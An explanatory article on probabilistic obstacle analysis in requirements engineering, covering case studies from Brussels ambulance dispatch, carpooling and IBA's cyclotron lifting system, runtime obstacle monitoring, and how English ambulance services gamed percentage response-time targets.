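The experts put the smoke detector's failure rate at 2.1% to 3%, so a broken detector is certain to break the target, which allows 2%, but only by a small margin. A slightly less strict target would make this obstacle acceptable, but wrong smoke notifications would still be a problem.

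The battery's result doesn't fit the paper's estimates. The first expert put the battery's failure rate at about 2.5%, but the second put it at about 0.1%, well within the allowance. Since the second expert has 55% of the weight, most rounds should meet the target, so the battery can't be certain to miss it.

The Brussels study was larger, with 47 leaf obstacles. Five experienced paramedics gave a lowest, most likely and highest value for each obstacle that lacked data. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde allowed a 10% chance that the true value lay below this range and a 10% chance that it lay above, because people find absolute limits hard to judge. They used three obstacles with known statistics for calibration.

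The top goal was to resolve at least 95% of incidents. Every round fell short, with a spread of 92 points, so the calculated satisfaction rate was only a few per cent. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde explain that the model contained no countermeasures, so it described interventions in which nothing goes wrong. They add that such interventions are about as rare in practice as in the model, but they give no measured rate for comparison.

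Four obstacles each had a more than 90% chance of breaking the target on their own: cancelled mobilisations, switched-off mobile terminals, radio blackspots and failures to assign an available bed. Another 14 were certain not to break it on their own. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde say that using several experts reduced the number of obstacles that needed attention. The published counts don't clearly support this, because ruling out 14 obstacles leaves 33, while the first expert's estimates alone would have flagged 30.

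They also recommend consulting more experts or breaking an obstacle down further when its uncertainty spread is above 10 points. Despite its name, this spread doesn't measure how unsure the experts are. For example, statistics give a 33.3% probability that a terminal is switched off. If a switched-off terminal always defeats the goal, the satisfaction rate with that obstacle alone is 66.7%, and the spread is 28 points. Asking another paramedic would add nothing, because the rate is already known. The width of the whole distribution would better indicate where knowledge is missing.

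Another weakness is that the simulation draws each obstacle's probability separately, as if errors in the estimates were unrelated. Ignoring bias shared among experts distorts the result, much as ignoring a shared power supply does. Suppose ten independent obstacles each have a probability that is equally likely to be 0.5% or 1.5%, and any one of them defeats the goal. The satisfaction rate reaches 95% only if all ten are at 0.5%. With separate draws, this happens on average once in 1,024 rounds. But if one expert made all the estimates and is equally likely to be right about all of them or too optimistic about all of them, the chance is one in two.

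### Is a better estimate worth its cost?

An obstacle with a violation uncertainty near 0% or 100% hardly needs further study, because more data are unlikely to change the verdict. Data are more useful for an obstacle such as the fire alarm's network, whose violation uncertainty is 62%. But a study costs money, and the two measures don't show how much the study is worth.

In *Uncertainty, Risk, and Information Value in Software Requirements and Architecture* (2014), Emmanuel Letier, David Stefan and Earl Barr treat the choice of a design as a decision under uncertainty and calculate how much the decision-maker would gain from knowing the facts before choosing.

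Suppose a second network costs €30,000. There is a 60% chance that the existing network is unreliable, in which case leaving it without a backup would cost €100,000 in penalties. Without further information, the expected cost of doing nothing is €60,000, so the manager should buy the second network for €30,000. If a perfect study could first reveal whether the network is reliable, the manager would buy the backup only when necessary:

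0.6 × €30,000 + 0.4 × €0 = €18,000

The value of perfect information is €30,000 minus €18,000, or €12,000. No real study is perfect, so this is the most any study of the network could be worth. If the chance of an unreliable network were 95%, perfect information would be worth only €1,500, because the manager would almost certainly buy the backup anyway.

The method requires a value for each outcome, which is harder to set for a late ambulance than for a contractual penalty. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde don't include such a calculation, and list the costs and benefits of reducing uncertainty as future work.

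### Counting obstacles while the system runs

Even good estimates go out of date when traffic, equipment or staff change. In 2017, Cailliau and van Lamsweerde proposed counting how often leaf obstacles occur in the running system and using the results to choose its countermeasures.

One of their examples is a flood warning system that measures the speed of a river with an ultrasound sensor. Dusty air is one of the obstacles. In the model, this obstacle occurs if the air is dusty at three observations in a row, one second apart.

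A small program called a monitor checks for this pattern. The software starts a new copy of the monitor at every observation, and each copy reads the following observations until the outcome is certain. The copy reports "true" if the obstacle has occurred, "false" if the obstacle can no longer occur from that starting point, and "inconclusive" until then.

Suppose the system passes through the states A, B, B, C, C, A, A, C, and the air is dusty in A and B but not in C. The first copy reads A, B, B and reports "true". The second reads B, B, C and reports "false". By the end, all eight copies have a result:

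| Starting state | Copies | "True" | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| B | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| C | 3 | 0 | 0% |

The obstacle's rate is the highest share for any state, 33%, in line with the worst-state definition that this paper introduced. The share across all starting points is only 12.5%. (The paper gives 50% for state A because it treats one copy as inconclusive, but the final observation isn't dusty, which settles the matter.)

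Eight observations are far too few for a reliable rate. Cailliau uses the standard formula for the margin of error at 95% confidence:

margin = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

In this formula, p is the obstacle's rate and n is the number of observations. If dust occurs in 20% of observations, a margin of one percentage point requires about 6,150 observations, or an hour and 42 minutes at one per second. After half an hour, the margin is 1.8 points. Only time spent in the relevant state counts, so a rarely visited state takes much longer to measure.

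The true margins will often be wider, because the formula is valid only for independent observations. Dusty air can last for minutes, so 1,800 observations in half an hour may cover only a few dusty spells. Rare obstacles also take longer to measure. If 0.5% of ambulances break down, estimating the rate to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 19,000 mobilisations. The Brussels service handles about 250 incidents a day, so it would need eleven weeks even if each incident involved one ambulance.

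Old observations can hide a change in how often an obstacle occurs. If it has occurred in 5 of 10 cases and then occurs in all of the next 10, its measured rate jumps from 50% to 75%. If it has occurred in 5 of 1,000 cases, ten more occurrences in a row raise the rate only from 0.5% to 1.5%. Cailliau therefore suggests keeping only recent results, such as the last 100. The measured rate then follows changes faster, but with 100 results and a true rate of 20%, the margin of error is almost 8 percentage points.

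The software can also combine its counts with the experts' estimates. In one version, Cailliau represents the counts by a beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability, and updates the earlier estimate with Bayes' theorem. Suppose the experts' estimate carries the same weight as 2 observed failures in 100 cases, and the monitors then record 12 failures in 200. The updated estimate is 14 in 300, or 4.7%, which is between the experts' 2% and the monitors' 6%. It moves closer to the monitors' figure as they record more cases.

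### When to change countermeasures, and which to choose

The software feeds the measured rates into the decision diagram and compares the top goal's satisfaction rate with the required one. Suppose dust affects 5% of speed measurements and false echoes affect 2%, independently. The satisfaction rate for accurate measurements is then 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.931, or 93.1%. If the required rate is 92%, the sensor is good enough. The paper calls for a change here, which must be a slip. If dust affected 7% of measurements, the satisfaction rate would drop to 91.1%, and the software would look for other countermeasures.

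In a simulation of the flood system, the ultrasound sensor began to fail at 08:26, and the software switched to a camera. At 09:21 the camera's images became too noisy, and the software switched back to the sensor. The calculated rate also dipped below the required rate for two seconds at 08:47, because there were too few observations. The software did not switch in response, but it checked only every five minutes, and a check during those two seconds could have caused an unnecessary switch. It would be safer to switch only when the whole margin of error lies below the required rate.

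The analysts prepare the possible countermeasures in advance and give each one a cost. When a goal falls short, the software makes its choice in two steps:

1. Find the lowest total cost at which some combination of countermeasures restores the required satisfaction rate.
2. Among the combinations with that cost, choose the one with the highest satisfaction rate.

Cailliau and van Lamsweerde apply this to six countermeasures for the flood system, which has to warn people in at least 80% of cases. Their table includes these combinations:

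| Combination | Cost | Satisfaction rate |
|---|---|---|
| No countermeasures | 0 | 52% |
| First pair | 2 | 68% |
| Second pair | 2 | 72% |
| Third pair | 2 | 81% |
| Third pair with two more | 4 | 77% |

The software chooses the third pair. Adding two more countermeasures to it costs twice as much and lowers the satisfaction rate by 4 points, because a countermeasure can replace a component that was working better. The software therefore has to evaluate each combination as a whole rather than add up the benefits of its parts.

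Cailliau's cooling system for spent nuclear fuel also has six possible countermeasures, which can be combined in 64 ways, including none. Of these, 24 reach the required satisfaction rate of 95%. The best of the cheapest combinations provides for cooling system repairs and backup power, and it raises the rate from about 82% to 97%. In both examples, every countermeasure has a cost of 1, so "cheapest" means "fewest". Real costs would be harder to set, since a camera uses electricity and a new dispatching rule may tire the crews.

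Putting cost first can also lead to poor choices. If one combination reaches 95.1% for €20,000 and another reaches 99% for €21,000, the rule selects the first, although most managers would probably pay the extra €1,000. The search also slows down when there are many countermeasures, because the number of combinations grows as quickly as it does for obstacles.

A countermeasure can itself fail, so Cailliau checks whether the obstacles to it are worth studying. He calculates the top goal's satisfaction rate twice, once assuming the countermeasure always works and once assuming it never does. For a second pump in the cooling system, the rates are 94.94% and 81.74%. Because they differ by about 13 percentage points, he considers it worth finding out what could stop the second pump.

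The same approach works with uncertain estimates. The analyst sets a limit on the violation uncertainty, such as 5%, instead of requiring the satisfaction rate to reach the target. In another version of the cooling example, with a required rate of 80%, repairing the cooling system was enough by itself because it reduced the violation uncertainty from 89.8% to 2.9%.

### Three simulated shifts in Brussels

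Cailliau and van Lamsweerde tested their monitoring on dispatching software they had written for a simulated Brussels ambulance service. The service had 15 ambulances and ten incidents at a time, and handled 100 incidents over four hours. A second program simulated the crews and dispatchers, including driving the ambulances and pressing buttons on their terminals. The monitoring program checked 158 leaf obstacles every second and checked whether to change countermeasures every five minutes.

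They ran three scenarios:

- **Rush hour.** More ambulances got stuck in traffic. The software began to send another ambulance when the first was in a jam, and allowed crews more time to drive from the scene to the hospital.
- **Mobilisation on the road.** Crews prefer to return to their station between incidents during the day, so the required rate for avoiding mobilisations on the road rose from 50% at night to 80%. The software began to choose ambulances at their stations first.
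- **Forgotten buttons.** Late at night, crews often forgot to report their status. The software began to detect it automatically.

In each scenario, the satisfaction rate of the affected goal returned to its required level. The monitors also exposed faults in the model, such as missing conditions and unrealistic time limits.

The results show that the parts work together, but they are weak evidence that patients would benefit. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde had prepared a suitable countermeasure for each problem before they simulated it. During rush hour, part of the improvement came from extending a goal's time limit, which doesn't get patients to hospital sooner. The satisfaction rate also came from the same goal model used to select the countermeasures, so an error in the model could affect both which countermeasures were selected and how well they appeared to work.

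Another problem was that finding the best combination took about two minutes. The simulation ran ten times faster than real time, so about 20 simulated minutes passed before the change took effect. In a real control room the delay would be about two minutes, which is short compared with a rush hour.

### Obstacles that nobody listed

Cailliau proves that the actual satisfaction rate is at least as high as the calculated rate, but the proof requires a complete list of obstacles. Overlooked obstacles are treated as having zero probability, which can make the calculated rate too high.

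The size of the error depends on how often the missing obstacles defeat the goal. If that share is u, and the missing obstacles are independent of the listed ones, then

actual rate = calculated rate × (1 − u)

In the ambulance example, if obstacles missing from the model defeat 3% of responses, the satisfaction rate would fall from 0.928 to 0.900. But nobody can estimate u from the model, because it contains only the listed obstacles. An analyst can add a leaf obstacle called "other causes", but its probability will be a guess unless the service has compared earlier calculations with real results.

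Ranges don't solve this problem. The fire alarm simulation gives satisfaction rates between 80% and 90%, but this interval covers only uncertainty about the listed obstacles. If the building also has a locked emergency exit that isn't in the model, the true rate could be below 80%. Consulting more experts can narrow the interval without bringing it closer to the true rate, although one of them may mention the exit.

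Monitoring leaf obstacles also misses problems that the model leaves out. Suppose a bridge closes and ambulances have to take a long detour. If the model has no obstacle for this, the monitored rates and the satisfaction rate calculated from them can stay the same while more callers wait too long.

The service can discover the gap by monitoring the top goal directly, counting how many callers get an ambulance within 14 minutes. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde's monitors could do this, since they can check a goal's formula as well as an obstacle's. In the Brussels experiments, however, the top goal's rate was calculated from the leaf obstacles. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde leave "unknown unknowns" to future work and suggest that machine learning might help identify new obstacles while a system runs.

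A large gap between the calculated and observed rates would show up quickly. Suppose the calculation gives 95% but the service reaches only 90% of callers in time. With 250 calls a day, the margin of error for the observed rate is 3.7 points after one day and 1.4 points after a week, both smaller than the 5-point gap. Measuring the rate to within one point takes about two weeks.

A gap between the calculated and observed rates can have more than one cause. An obstacle may be missing, or the model may be wrong about how obstacles combine, for example by treating two failures as independent when they usually occur together. Comparing the two rates for each subgoal narrows the search. If allocation and mobilisation match the model but arrival doesn't, the analyst should look at what happens on the road. The comparison can also miss an unlisted obstacle if other errors in the model lower the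 calculated rate by about as much as the obstacle lowers the observed one.

For systems that rarely have to act, there may be too little experience to compare. Cailliau's cooling system has to supply water in 99% of cases when normal cooling is lost, but a plant may go for years without such an emergency. Tests can provide some evidence, but the system would have to pass 299 independent tests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that it works at least 99% of the time. Even then, the tests might not reproduce the conditions of a real emergency, such as a flood that stops the pump and keeps the repair crew away.

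## How well has the method worked in real projects?

The most direct way to test a calculated satisfaction rate is to run the system and compare the rate with how often the goal is actually satisfied. Neither Cailliau and van Lamsweerde nor the other groups doing similar work report such a comparison. Their case studies show whether people can build the models and supply the probabilities, and what engineers do with the results.

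In his thesis, Cailliau evaluates the method's correctness, performance, applicability, utility and usability. Correctness here means that the programs calculate what the definitions specify. None of the five criteria covers whether a calculated rate matches reality.

| Case study | Source of the probabilities | Goals | Obstacles | Calculated rate | Required rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpooling, 2013 | The researchers and their colleagues | 39 | 98 | 28% | 95% |
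| Carpooling, 2018 | The researchers and their colleagues | 44 | 109 | 37% | 95% |
| Lifting system at IBA | IBA's engineers | 22 | 43 | 91.46% | 99.99% |
| Brussels ambulances, 2018 | Cailliau | 56 | 84 | 6% | 95% |

### Two models of one carpooling service

The carpooling software matches drivers who have empty seats with passengers going the same way. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde did the calculations for their 2013 model in a spreadsheet. Most of the model's 63 leaf obstacles are rare, with an average probability of about 1.5%, but nearly all of them can ruin a ride, so the satisfaction rate is only 28%.

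Six obstacles were critical on their own. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde also tested all 1,953 pairs and report that 470 were critical, including 63 that contain none of the six. These counts can't all be right. Only 357 pairs contain at least one of the six, so at most 357 + 63 = 420 pairs can be critical. The 470 is probably a misprint for 420.

Cailliau's 2018 model of the same service has a few more obstacles and some lower probability estimates. For example, the estimate for a wrongly entered departure point fell from 3% to 1.5%. The satisfaction rate rose to 37%, close to the 39% that results from counting each of the 2013 obstacles once. Only three obstacles were still critical on their own (traffic jams, wrong contact information and late passengers), and the number of critical pairs without any of these fell to two. The estimates still came from personal experience, so these changes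 reflect a different model and guesses, not new data about rides.

The models behind the 28% and 37% figures leave out countermeasures, such as finding another driver when the first one cancels. Neither figure is therefore a forecast for a service that anyone would run, and a carpooling company's records couldn't be used to confirm or refute either one.

### A 110-ton yoke

The only industrial case study in the thesis comes from IBA, a Belgian company that makes proton therapy equipment for treating cancer. Its C230 cyclotron, a particle accelerator, has a two-part yoke around it. Service engineers work inside the machine after a lifting system raises the upper part, which weighs more than 110 tons. The aim of the analysis was to find ways the lifting system could injure them.

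Cailliau built the models with a requirements engineer and the person in charge of the C230, both from IBA. They began with a general model of 220 safety goals, based on a manual that classifies injuries at work. They then removed the goals that didn't apply, such as those about transport accidents, which left 22.

IBA's engineers had already analysed the risks of the lifting system using FMECA (failure modes, effects and criticality analysis), which lists the ways a system can fail and rates how likely and how serious each failure is. The new analysis, which started from the goals, found risks that the first one had missed, along with extra ways to reduce them. Cailliau doesn't say how many. This is the most useful practical result in any of the case studies, but it came from the systematic search for obstacles, which doesn't require probabilities. A second analysis by another method might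 also have found something new.

The engineers rated each risk with a letter from A ("frequent") to F ("incredible"). Cailliau converted the letters into probabilities, from 0.1 for A down to 0.000001 for F, each a tenth of the one before. The resulting satisfaction rate was 91.46%, below the required 99.99%.

The letters are too imprecise to justify a four-digit satisfaction rate of 91.46%. If the true probabilities are between a third of the converted values and three times them, the rate could be anywhere from about 76% to 97%. The system would miss its target anywhere in that range, so that conclusion is more reliable than the exact rate. Taken literally, 91.46% means that someone gets hurt about one time in twelve. But the case study doesn't specify whether a "time" is one lift, one maintenance visit or one year, so nobody could compare the figure with IBA's accident records.

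Twelve obstacles were critical on their own, all with probabilities of 0.01 (grade B) or 0.001 (grade C). The target allows a failure probability of 0.0001 (grade D), so any obstacle that causes an injury by itself is critical if its grade is C or worse. The engineers could have found these obstacles by looking at their own grades.

Cailliau first reports that IBA's risk matrix rated all of the critical obstacles as intolerable, but later writes that it put some of them in a milder category because they cause only minor injuries. The method can't distinguish injuries by severity, because hurting oneself while moving a 20-kilogram pillar violates the safety goal just as being crushed by the yoke does. An analyst could work around this by setting separate goals for minor and major injuries, each with its own required rate.

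IBA's engineers adapted the method by splitting some leaf obstacles into smaller ones that they could rate more finely. Cailliau had generated FMECA tables from the obstacle trees, but the descriptions of effects had to be rewritten by hand to match the company's practice. The engineers identified 32 countermeasures, but Cailliau couldn't apply his procedure for choosing among them. The procedure needs an estimate of each countermeasure's effect, whereas IBA rates all the countermeasures together and keeps adding more until the remaining risk is acceptable. He suspected that some of the 32 were redundant.

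### A printer without paper in Brussels

Cailliau used his experience as a volunteer emergency medical technician in Brussels to estimate the probabilities of 34 of the 54 leaf obstacles in his ambulance model. The calculated satisfaction rate for resolving an incident was 6.2%. Seventeen obstacles were critical on their own, led by a printer that is out of paper (40%) and an allocated ambulance that is not at its station (33%).

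This model, like the 2015 model of the same service, has no countermeasures, so the 6% figure doesn't mean that the real service resolves only 6% of incidents. If an allocated ambulance is already on the road, the service can still send it to the patient, but the intervention counts as a failure in this model.

Cailliau again writes that the result agrees with the observed rate of ideal interventions, but does not give that rate. This is the closest any of the case studies comes to checking a prediction. The agreement is weak evidence, because both the estimates and the judgement that the result fits seem to rest on experience of the same service.

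He then added countermeasures to the model as 28 exceptions to eight goals. For example, if the allocated ambulance is not at its station, the service should mobilise it on the road. Writing these as exceptions kept the original goals readable. Otherwise, three countermeasures would have turned a one-line goal about mobilising an ambulance into a formula with four alternatives. But the case study doesn't give a satisfaction rate for the model with all its countermeasures, which one could compare with the service's records. The later runtime experiments used a simulated service, so they don't provide this comparison either.

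### Seconds of computing, unknown hours of work

Computing time doesn't limit the method at the sizes analysts have used. The random model with 10,000 goals and 10,000 obstacles took only 18 seconds. For the carpooling model, the program needed about a second to find the critical pairs, 3 seconds for groups of three and 30 seconds for groups of four.

Larger models would cause two problems. A million rounds of simulation on the model with 10,000 obstacles would take about an hour and 20 minutes, and in the worst case, a decision diagram doubles in size with each additional obstacle. Cailliau expects the diagrams for real models to stay well below this worst case. Those for the random models did, but the random models may not have the same structure as real ones.

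None of the case studies reports how many hours people spent building the models and agreeing on estimates. Cailliau and his colleagues acted as the analysts. Cailliau acknowledges that someone still needs to compare the costs of training and modelling with those of other techniques, and to test whether risk analysts can use the method without its inventors.

### What other groups have done

*Experiential probabilistic assessment of cloud services* (Fahmideh, Beydoun and Low, 2020) applied the formulas to moving software into the cloud. Its case is based on InformIT, a small Swedish company that wanted to run its document-processing system on Microsoft Azure. The probabilities came from the system architect's judgement, discussions with developers and the software's past performance.

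Several of the published results don't follow from the inputs. The table includes one from a smaller example about Amazon's storage service.

| Result | Published | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon: probability of extra management effort | 0.205 | 0.795 |
| Azure: satisfaction rate for fast document processing | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Azure: violation severity of incompatible programming interfaces | 0.02 | 0.66 |
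| Azure: violation severity of incompatible data types | Not listed as critical | 0.44 |

The first error comes from leaving out the final subtraction from 1. The second probably comes from confusing success with failure, because the paper's intermediate figures give a failure probability of about 0.37. The last two matter most because they affect the ranking. Incompatible interfaces, with a probability of 72%, should be one of the worst obstacles, but their published severity is among the lowest. An architect using these severities would prioritize slow message handling, which has a severity of 0.04.

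The Amazon example also uses the same inputs as the lost ambulance example (20%, 10% and 95%), although Fahmideh and colleagues say the 20% came from a week of upload tests. They write that nobody has yet used their approach in a complete migration and that the estimates still need to be compared with actual outcomes. The study shows that another group could adopt the method, but also that analysts who calculate by hand can miss obstacles the method should reveal.

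A related approach comes from technology qualification, the process of showing with acceptable confidence that a new technology will work within specified limits. Sabetzadeh, Falessi and colleagues developed it in *Combining Goal Models, Expert Elicitation, and Probabilistic Simulation* (2011), a year before Cailliau and van Lamsweerde published their framework. A longer account, *A goal-based approach for qualification of new technologies* (2013), concerns offshore systems and includes two industrial case studies and a survey.

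This is the best sign that industry can use probabilities in goal models, but it doesn't test the formulas behind the ambulance example. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde point out that the approach uses different rules for combining probabilities and has no goals of the form "in at least X% of cases".

Some recent obstacle analysis leaves out estimated probabilities. In *From Failure to Alignment*, Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) present REAL, a framework for systems that contain machine learning, and demonstrate it on a simulated car that has to detect pedestrians and brake. A program generates traffic scenarios and records failures, which the researchers group into obstacles, such as a pedestrian who is too small to detect reliably.

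In the failing scenarios, the original system hit the child every time. After the researchers made the car brake gently when it was only 30% confident that it had seen someone, it hit the child in 2 of 25 runs. These failure rates were measured rather than guessed, but they apply only to the chosen scenarios. With so few runs, the modified car's true rate in those scenarios could be anywhere from about 1% to 26%. The results also don't show how often a real car would meet a child in such conditions. Calculating an overall collision rate would require the kind of probabilities that REAL leaves out.

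Bennaceur and colleagues involved no practitioners and didn't compare REAL with another requirements process. One framework also isn't enough to show whether the field has moved away from probabilities.

### Are the rankings more reliable than the percentages?

The order of the obstacles is more reliable than the label "critical", which depends on the actual percentages. Suppose the researchers overestimated the probability of every obstacle in the 2018 carpooling model by a factor of two. Traffic jams would still come first, followed by wrong contact information and late passengers. But the satisfaction rate would be above 60% instead of 37%, and none of the three obstacles would be critical on its own.

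Errors in real estimates are rarely uniform. Cailliau's thesis contains three different figures for how often an allocated ambulance is not at its station: his estimate is 33%, the statistics used to test the paramedics give 50%, and "typical figures in the domain" give 5%. With a required rate of 95%, the violation severity is 28 points, 45 points or zero, respectively, so the same obstacle could be near the top of the list or not on it.

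The Brussels rankings also varied with who made the estimates and which model was used. When Cailliau used the estimates of five paramedics, seven obstacles each had a more than 90% chance of breaking the target on their own. Only three of them were among the 17 on his earlier list, and the obstacle that had ranked first, the printer without paper, was not among the seven. Part of the difference may come from the 20 obstacles he hadn't estimated himself. The 2015 study of the same service had named four such obstacles, and at most one of them, the blackspots, is among the seven. Cancelled mobilisations dropped out, although their rate in the thesis's statistics was 13%, well above the 5% that the target allows.

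It is also unclear how much the goal model adds to the ranking. For all 17 critical obstacles in Brussels and all three in the 2018 carpooling model, the violation severity is the obstacle's estimated probability minus 5 percentage points, so sorting them by probability gives the same order. The model's structure makes no difference here because each obstacle is enough to defeat the top goal.

The structure matters when an obstacle causes harm only in combination with another. In the 2018 carpooling model, a broken navigation device does no harm unless the driver also gets lost, and the two together ruin 6% of rides before the pickup. A simple sort would still rank the broken device above traffic jams.

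Cailliau offers another example to show that severity and probability give different rankings, but in this case too the probabilities match the severities. The example pairs a last-minute cancellation by the driver with a failed communication. This pair is listed with a probability of only 0.09%, yet it is almost as severe as the navigation pair, which has a probability of 6%. The 0.09% is the chance that both obstacles happen on the same ride, but either one is enough to ruin it, and the chance of at least one is 5.9%.

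The thesis lists other limitations that could affect the rankings and the percentages. Besides treating obstacles as independent, the method doesn't represent differences in reliability between people or devices doing the same job. It also ignores how countermeasures affect soft goals, so a change that prevents delays but exhausts the crews looks like a pure gain.

Both claims could be tested on an existing service. To test the percentages, analysts could add the Brussels service's actual countermeasures to the model, calculate the satisfaction rate without seeing the service's results, and compare that rate with a few weeks of records. To test the rankings, dispatchers could first write down which obstacles they would fix. If the method ranked different obstacles highest, the service could fix one from each list and measure which change helped more patients.

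## What happened when ambulance services were held to a percentage target?

A satisfaction rate can help an ambulance service decide which obstacles to fix. But once managers' jobs depend on the rate, they may raise it in ways that don't help patients. English ambulance services have experience of this, because for decades the government set them standards of the same form as the 14-minute goal.

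In the late 1990s, ambulance services began sorting emergency calls by urgency. Category A was for calls that might be immediately life-threatening, and by March 2001 services had to be reaching 75% of these within 8 minutes. In a goal model, this would be an 8-minute goal with a required satisfaction rate of 0.75. A second standard required services to reach 95% of category A calls within 14 minutes in urban areas or 19 minutes in rural ones.

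From 2002 to 2005, the government gave each service an annual rating of zero to three stars. A service that reached fewer than 65% of category A calls within 8 minutes got no stars. The government then publicly named it as failing, and its chief executive could lose their job.

### Improvement where it affected the stars

Bevan and Hamblin (2009) found in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* that results improved quickly, but mainly on the standards that mattered most for the rating. Categories B and C were for less urgent calls.

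| Standard | Role in the star rating | Services meeting it, 2000–01 (of 32) | Services meeting it, 2004–05 (of 31) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of category A within 8 minutes | Key target | 3 | 26 |
| 95% of category A within 14 or 19 minutes | Key target | 19 | 25 |
| 95% of categories B and C within 14 or 19 minutes | Lesser target until 2004 | 13 | 7 |
| 75% of categories B and C within 8 minutes | None | 1 | 1 |

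London's service was the worst in 2000–01, reaching 42% of category A calls within 8 minutes. After a programme of better planning and management, it reached 75.1%. The decline for less urgent calls is harder to judge. Services may have neglected these patients to protect their ratings, but the categories also exist so that urgent calls get priority.

Wales set the same 8-minute target for the same year but had no star ratings. When the Welsh service missed it, the government lowered the target to 65% in 2004 and 60% in 2005, and the service missed those too. England averaged at least 75% from 2003, while Wales and Scotland stayed below 60%. Welsh auditors found that the Welsh service spent more per head than rural English services, so a lack of money doesn't explain the gap. Bevan and Hamblin conclude that a target works when missing it damages an organisation's reputation. If they are right,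 the percentage alone had little effect, and the threat to reputation probably explains much of the cheating as well as the improvement.

### Records that stopped at 8 minutes

A chart of honestly recorded response times should show slower responses becoming gradually rarer, with some random variation but no jump at 8 minutes. In some English services, inspectors found a spike at 8 minutes and too few responses just after it. Bevan and Hood (2006) show both patterns side by side in *What's Measured Is What Matters* and infer that staff had changed times of between 8 and 9 minutes to less than 8.

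The inspectors, from the Commission for Health Improvement, tested this by fitting a trend to the responses recorded between 7:01 and 8:00, using it to predict the number between 8:01 and 9:00, and comparing the prediction with the records. In most of the services where they judged the break significant, the recorded number was outside the range where chance alone would put it 95% of the time. They concluded that about a third of services had "corrected" their times.

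Not every spike was a sign of cheating. One service had a spike at every minute because staff had entered many of the times by hand and rounded them. Crews hurrying to beat a limit could also cause some genuine bunching before it, though probably not a sharp spike at exactly 8 minutes.

The inspectors estimated that corrections improved a service's result by at most 6%, while results had risen by up to 20% since 1999. Most of the improvement therefore can't have come from altered times. But a 6% gain could still lift a service from 71% to the 75% it needed.

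The misreporting also continued after it was discovered. In 2006, a government audit found that six of 31 services had failed to record their times accurately. Some started the clock late, and others changed a call's category to suit the time achieved. In Wiltshire, control room staff altered the times of nearly 600 category A calls between April 2005 and July 2006, although the inspectors had already identified the service as one of the worst offenders.

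Bevan and Hood are more sceptical about the improvements than Bevan and Hamblin. They point out that nobody systematically audited the data, so the evidence of cheating came from scattered inquiries. They also argue that services may have made real gains on the target by letting care that nobody measured get worse. The comparison with Wales and Scotland makes it unlikely that the gains were mostly fictitious, but it can't rule out harm to unmeasured care.

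### What a percentage target rewards

Even without false records, a percentage target gives managers reasons to make choices that can harm patients.

Once a call has passed the limit, reaching the patient sooner no longer improves the percentage. Suppose one patient has waited 9 minutes, another has just called, and the only free ambulance is five minutes from both. Sending it to the second patient adds a success, but sending it to the first does not. The 14- or 19-minute standard protects the first patient only until that limit passes too. The inspectors reported a common view among staff that arriving after 8.01 minutes and saving the patient counted as a failure.

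An ambulance service gains nothing on the 8-minute target by arriving in 5 minutes instead of 8, but the extra 3 minutes can be fatal for someone in cardiac arrest. In a Scottish study that Bevan and Hamblin cite, 6% of the patients whom ambulances reached within 14 minutes survived to leave hospital. The researchers estimated that reaching them within 8 or 5 minutes would have raised this to between 8% and 10%.

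The target also lets a service choose which calls to reach late. Suppose 80% of calls come from towns and 20% from villages. A service that reaches 80% of town calls and 55% of village calls in time reaches 75% overall. It could reach 75.2% overall with 94% of town calls and no village calls. Critics alleged that some services moved ambulances from rural to urban areas. Bevan and Hamblin describe this as a logical response to the target, although they doubt that its designers would have accepted it.

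Finally, a service can improve its percentage by changing which calls it counts. The share of emergency calls in category A ranged from under 10% in some services to over 50% in others. Staff in many services alleged that control rooms put calls in category A only if an ambulance could reach them in time, or reclassified them afterwards. The inspectors found hard evidence of this in only one case. But with differences this large, two services with the same 75% may have been counting very different groups of patients.

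A service also has little reason to exceed the target. According to the National Audit Office's *Transforming NHS ambulance services* (2011), services reached 74.3% of category A calls within 8 minutes in 2009–10, and individual services ranged only from 70.8% to 78.3%. This fits Bevan and Hood's argument that targets make performance cluster near the required level. However, mergers had left fewer and larger services by then, which would also have narrowed the range.

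### The reform of 2017

By 2017, half of all emergency calls had an 8-minute target and the other half had no national target. Bruce Keogh, the national medical director, called for new standards in a letter published as NHS England's *Ambulance Response Programme* (2017). He objected that the first vehicle to arrive stopped the clock, even if it was a motorbike and the patient needed to go to hospital. This happened to a quarter of the patients who needed hospital treatment. Services often sent several vehicles to one patient to stop the clock sooner, and one in four ambulances turned back before reaching the scene.

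The medical case for the target was also weak for most of the calls it covered. In *Ambulance Response Programme*, Turner, Jacques and colleagues (2017) found good evidence that faster responses save lives in cardiac arrest, but cardiac arrests make up only 0.6% of emergency calls. A British study of 12,319 patients with apparently life-threatening emergencies had found no difference in deaths when the response took longer than 8 minutes.

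The reform replaced the 8-minute target with these standards, in minutes:

| Category | Expected share of calls | Mean | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (life-threatening) | 8% | 7 | 15 |
| 2 (emergency) | 48% | 18 | 40 |
| 3 (urgent) | 34% | None | 120 |
| 4 (less urgent) | 10% | None | 180 |

The 90th percentile is the time within which a service reaches 90% of its calls. The reform also changed when the clock starts and stops. In categories 2 and 3, if a patient goes to hospital by ambulance, the clock stops only when the vehicle that takes them arrives. Outside category 1, call handlers have up to 240 seconds, instead of 60, to identify the problem before the clock starts. A patient's real wait can therefore be up to four minutes longer than the recorded one.

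The strongest evidence was for the extra decision time, although Keogh called the evidence for the reform as a whole "comprehensive and compelling". Turner and colleagues compared services that tried this change with four that did not, and found that 23 of 30 indicators improved. They estimated that the change would free over 10,000 vehicle responses a week across England, because services would send fewer unnecessary vehicles.

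The new categories had a weaker test, because the three services that tried them had no comparison group. Turner and colleagues write that they can't call the new model "better" or "worse" than the old one. They also had no detailed data on patient outcomes. The trial didn't test the new standards either, because categories 2 to 4 had no time limits during it. Turner and colleagues recommended reporting means and 90th percentiles, partly because patients understand them, but left it to others to set standards. Their evaluation therefore offers no direct evidence of how managers respond to a standard based on a mean.

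### Which incentives remain?

Replacing the percentage target with a mean response time removes the cutoff at 8 minutes. Every minute saved then improves the result equally, whether the patient has waited five minutes or fifty.

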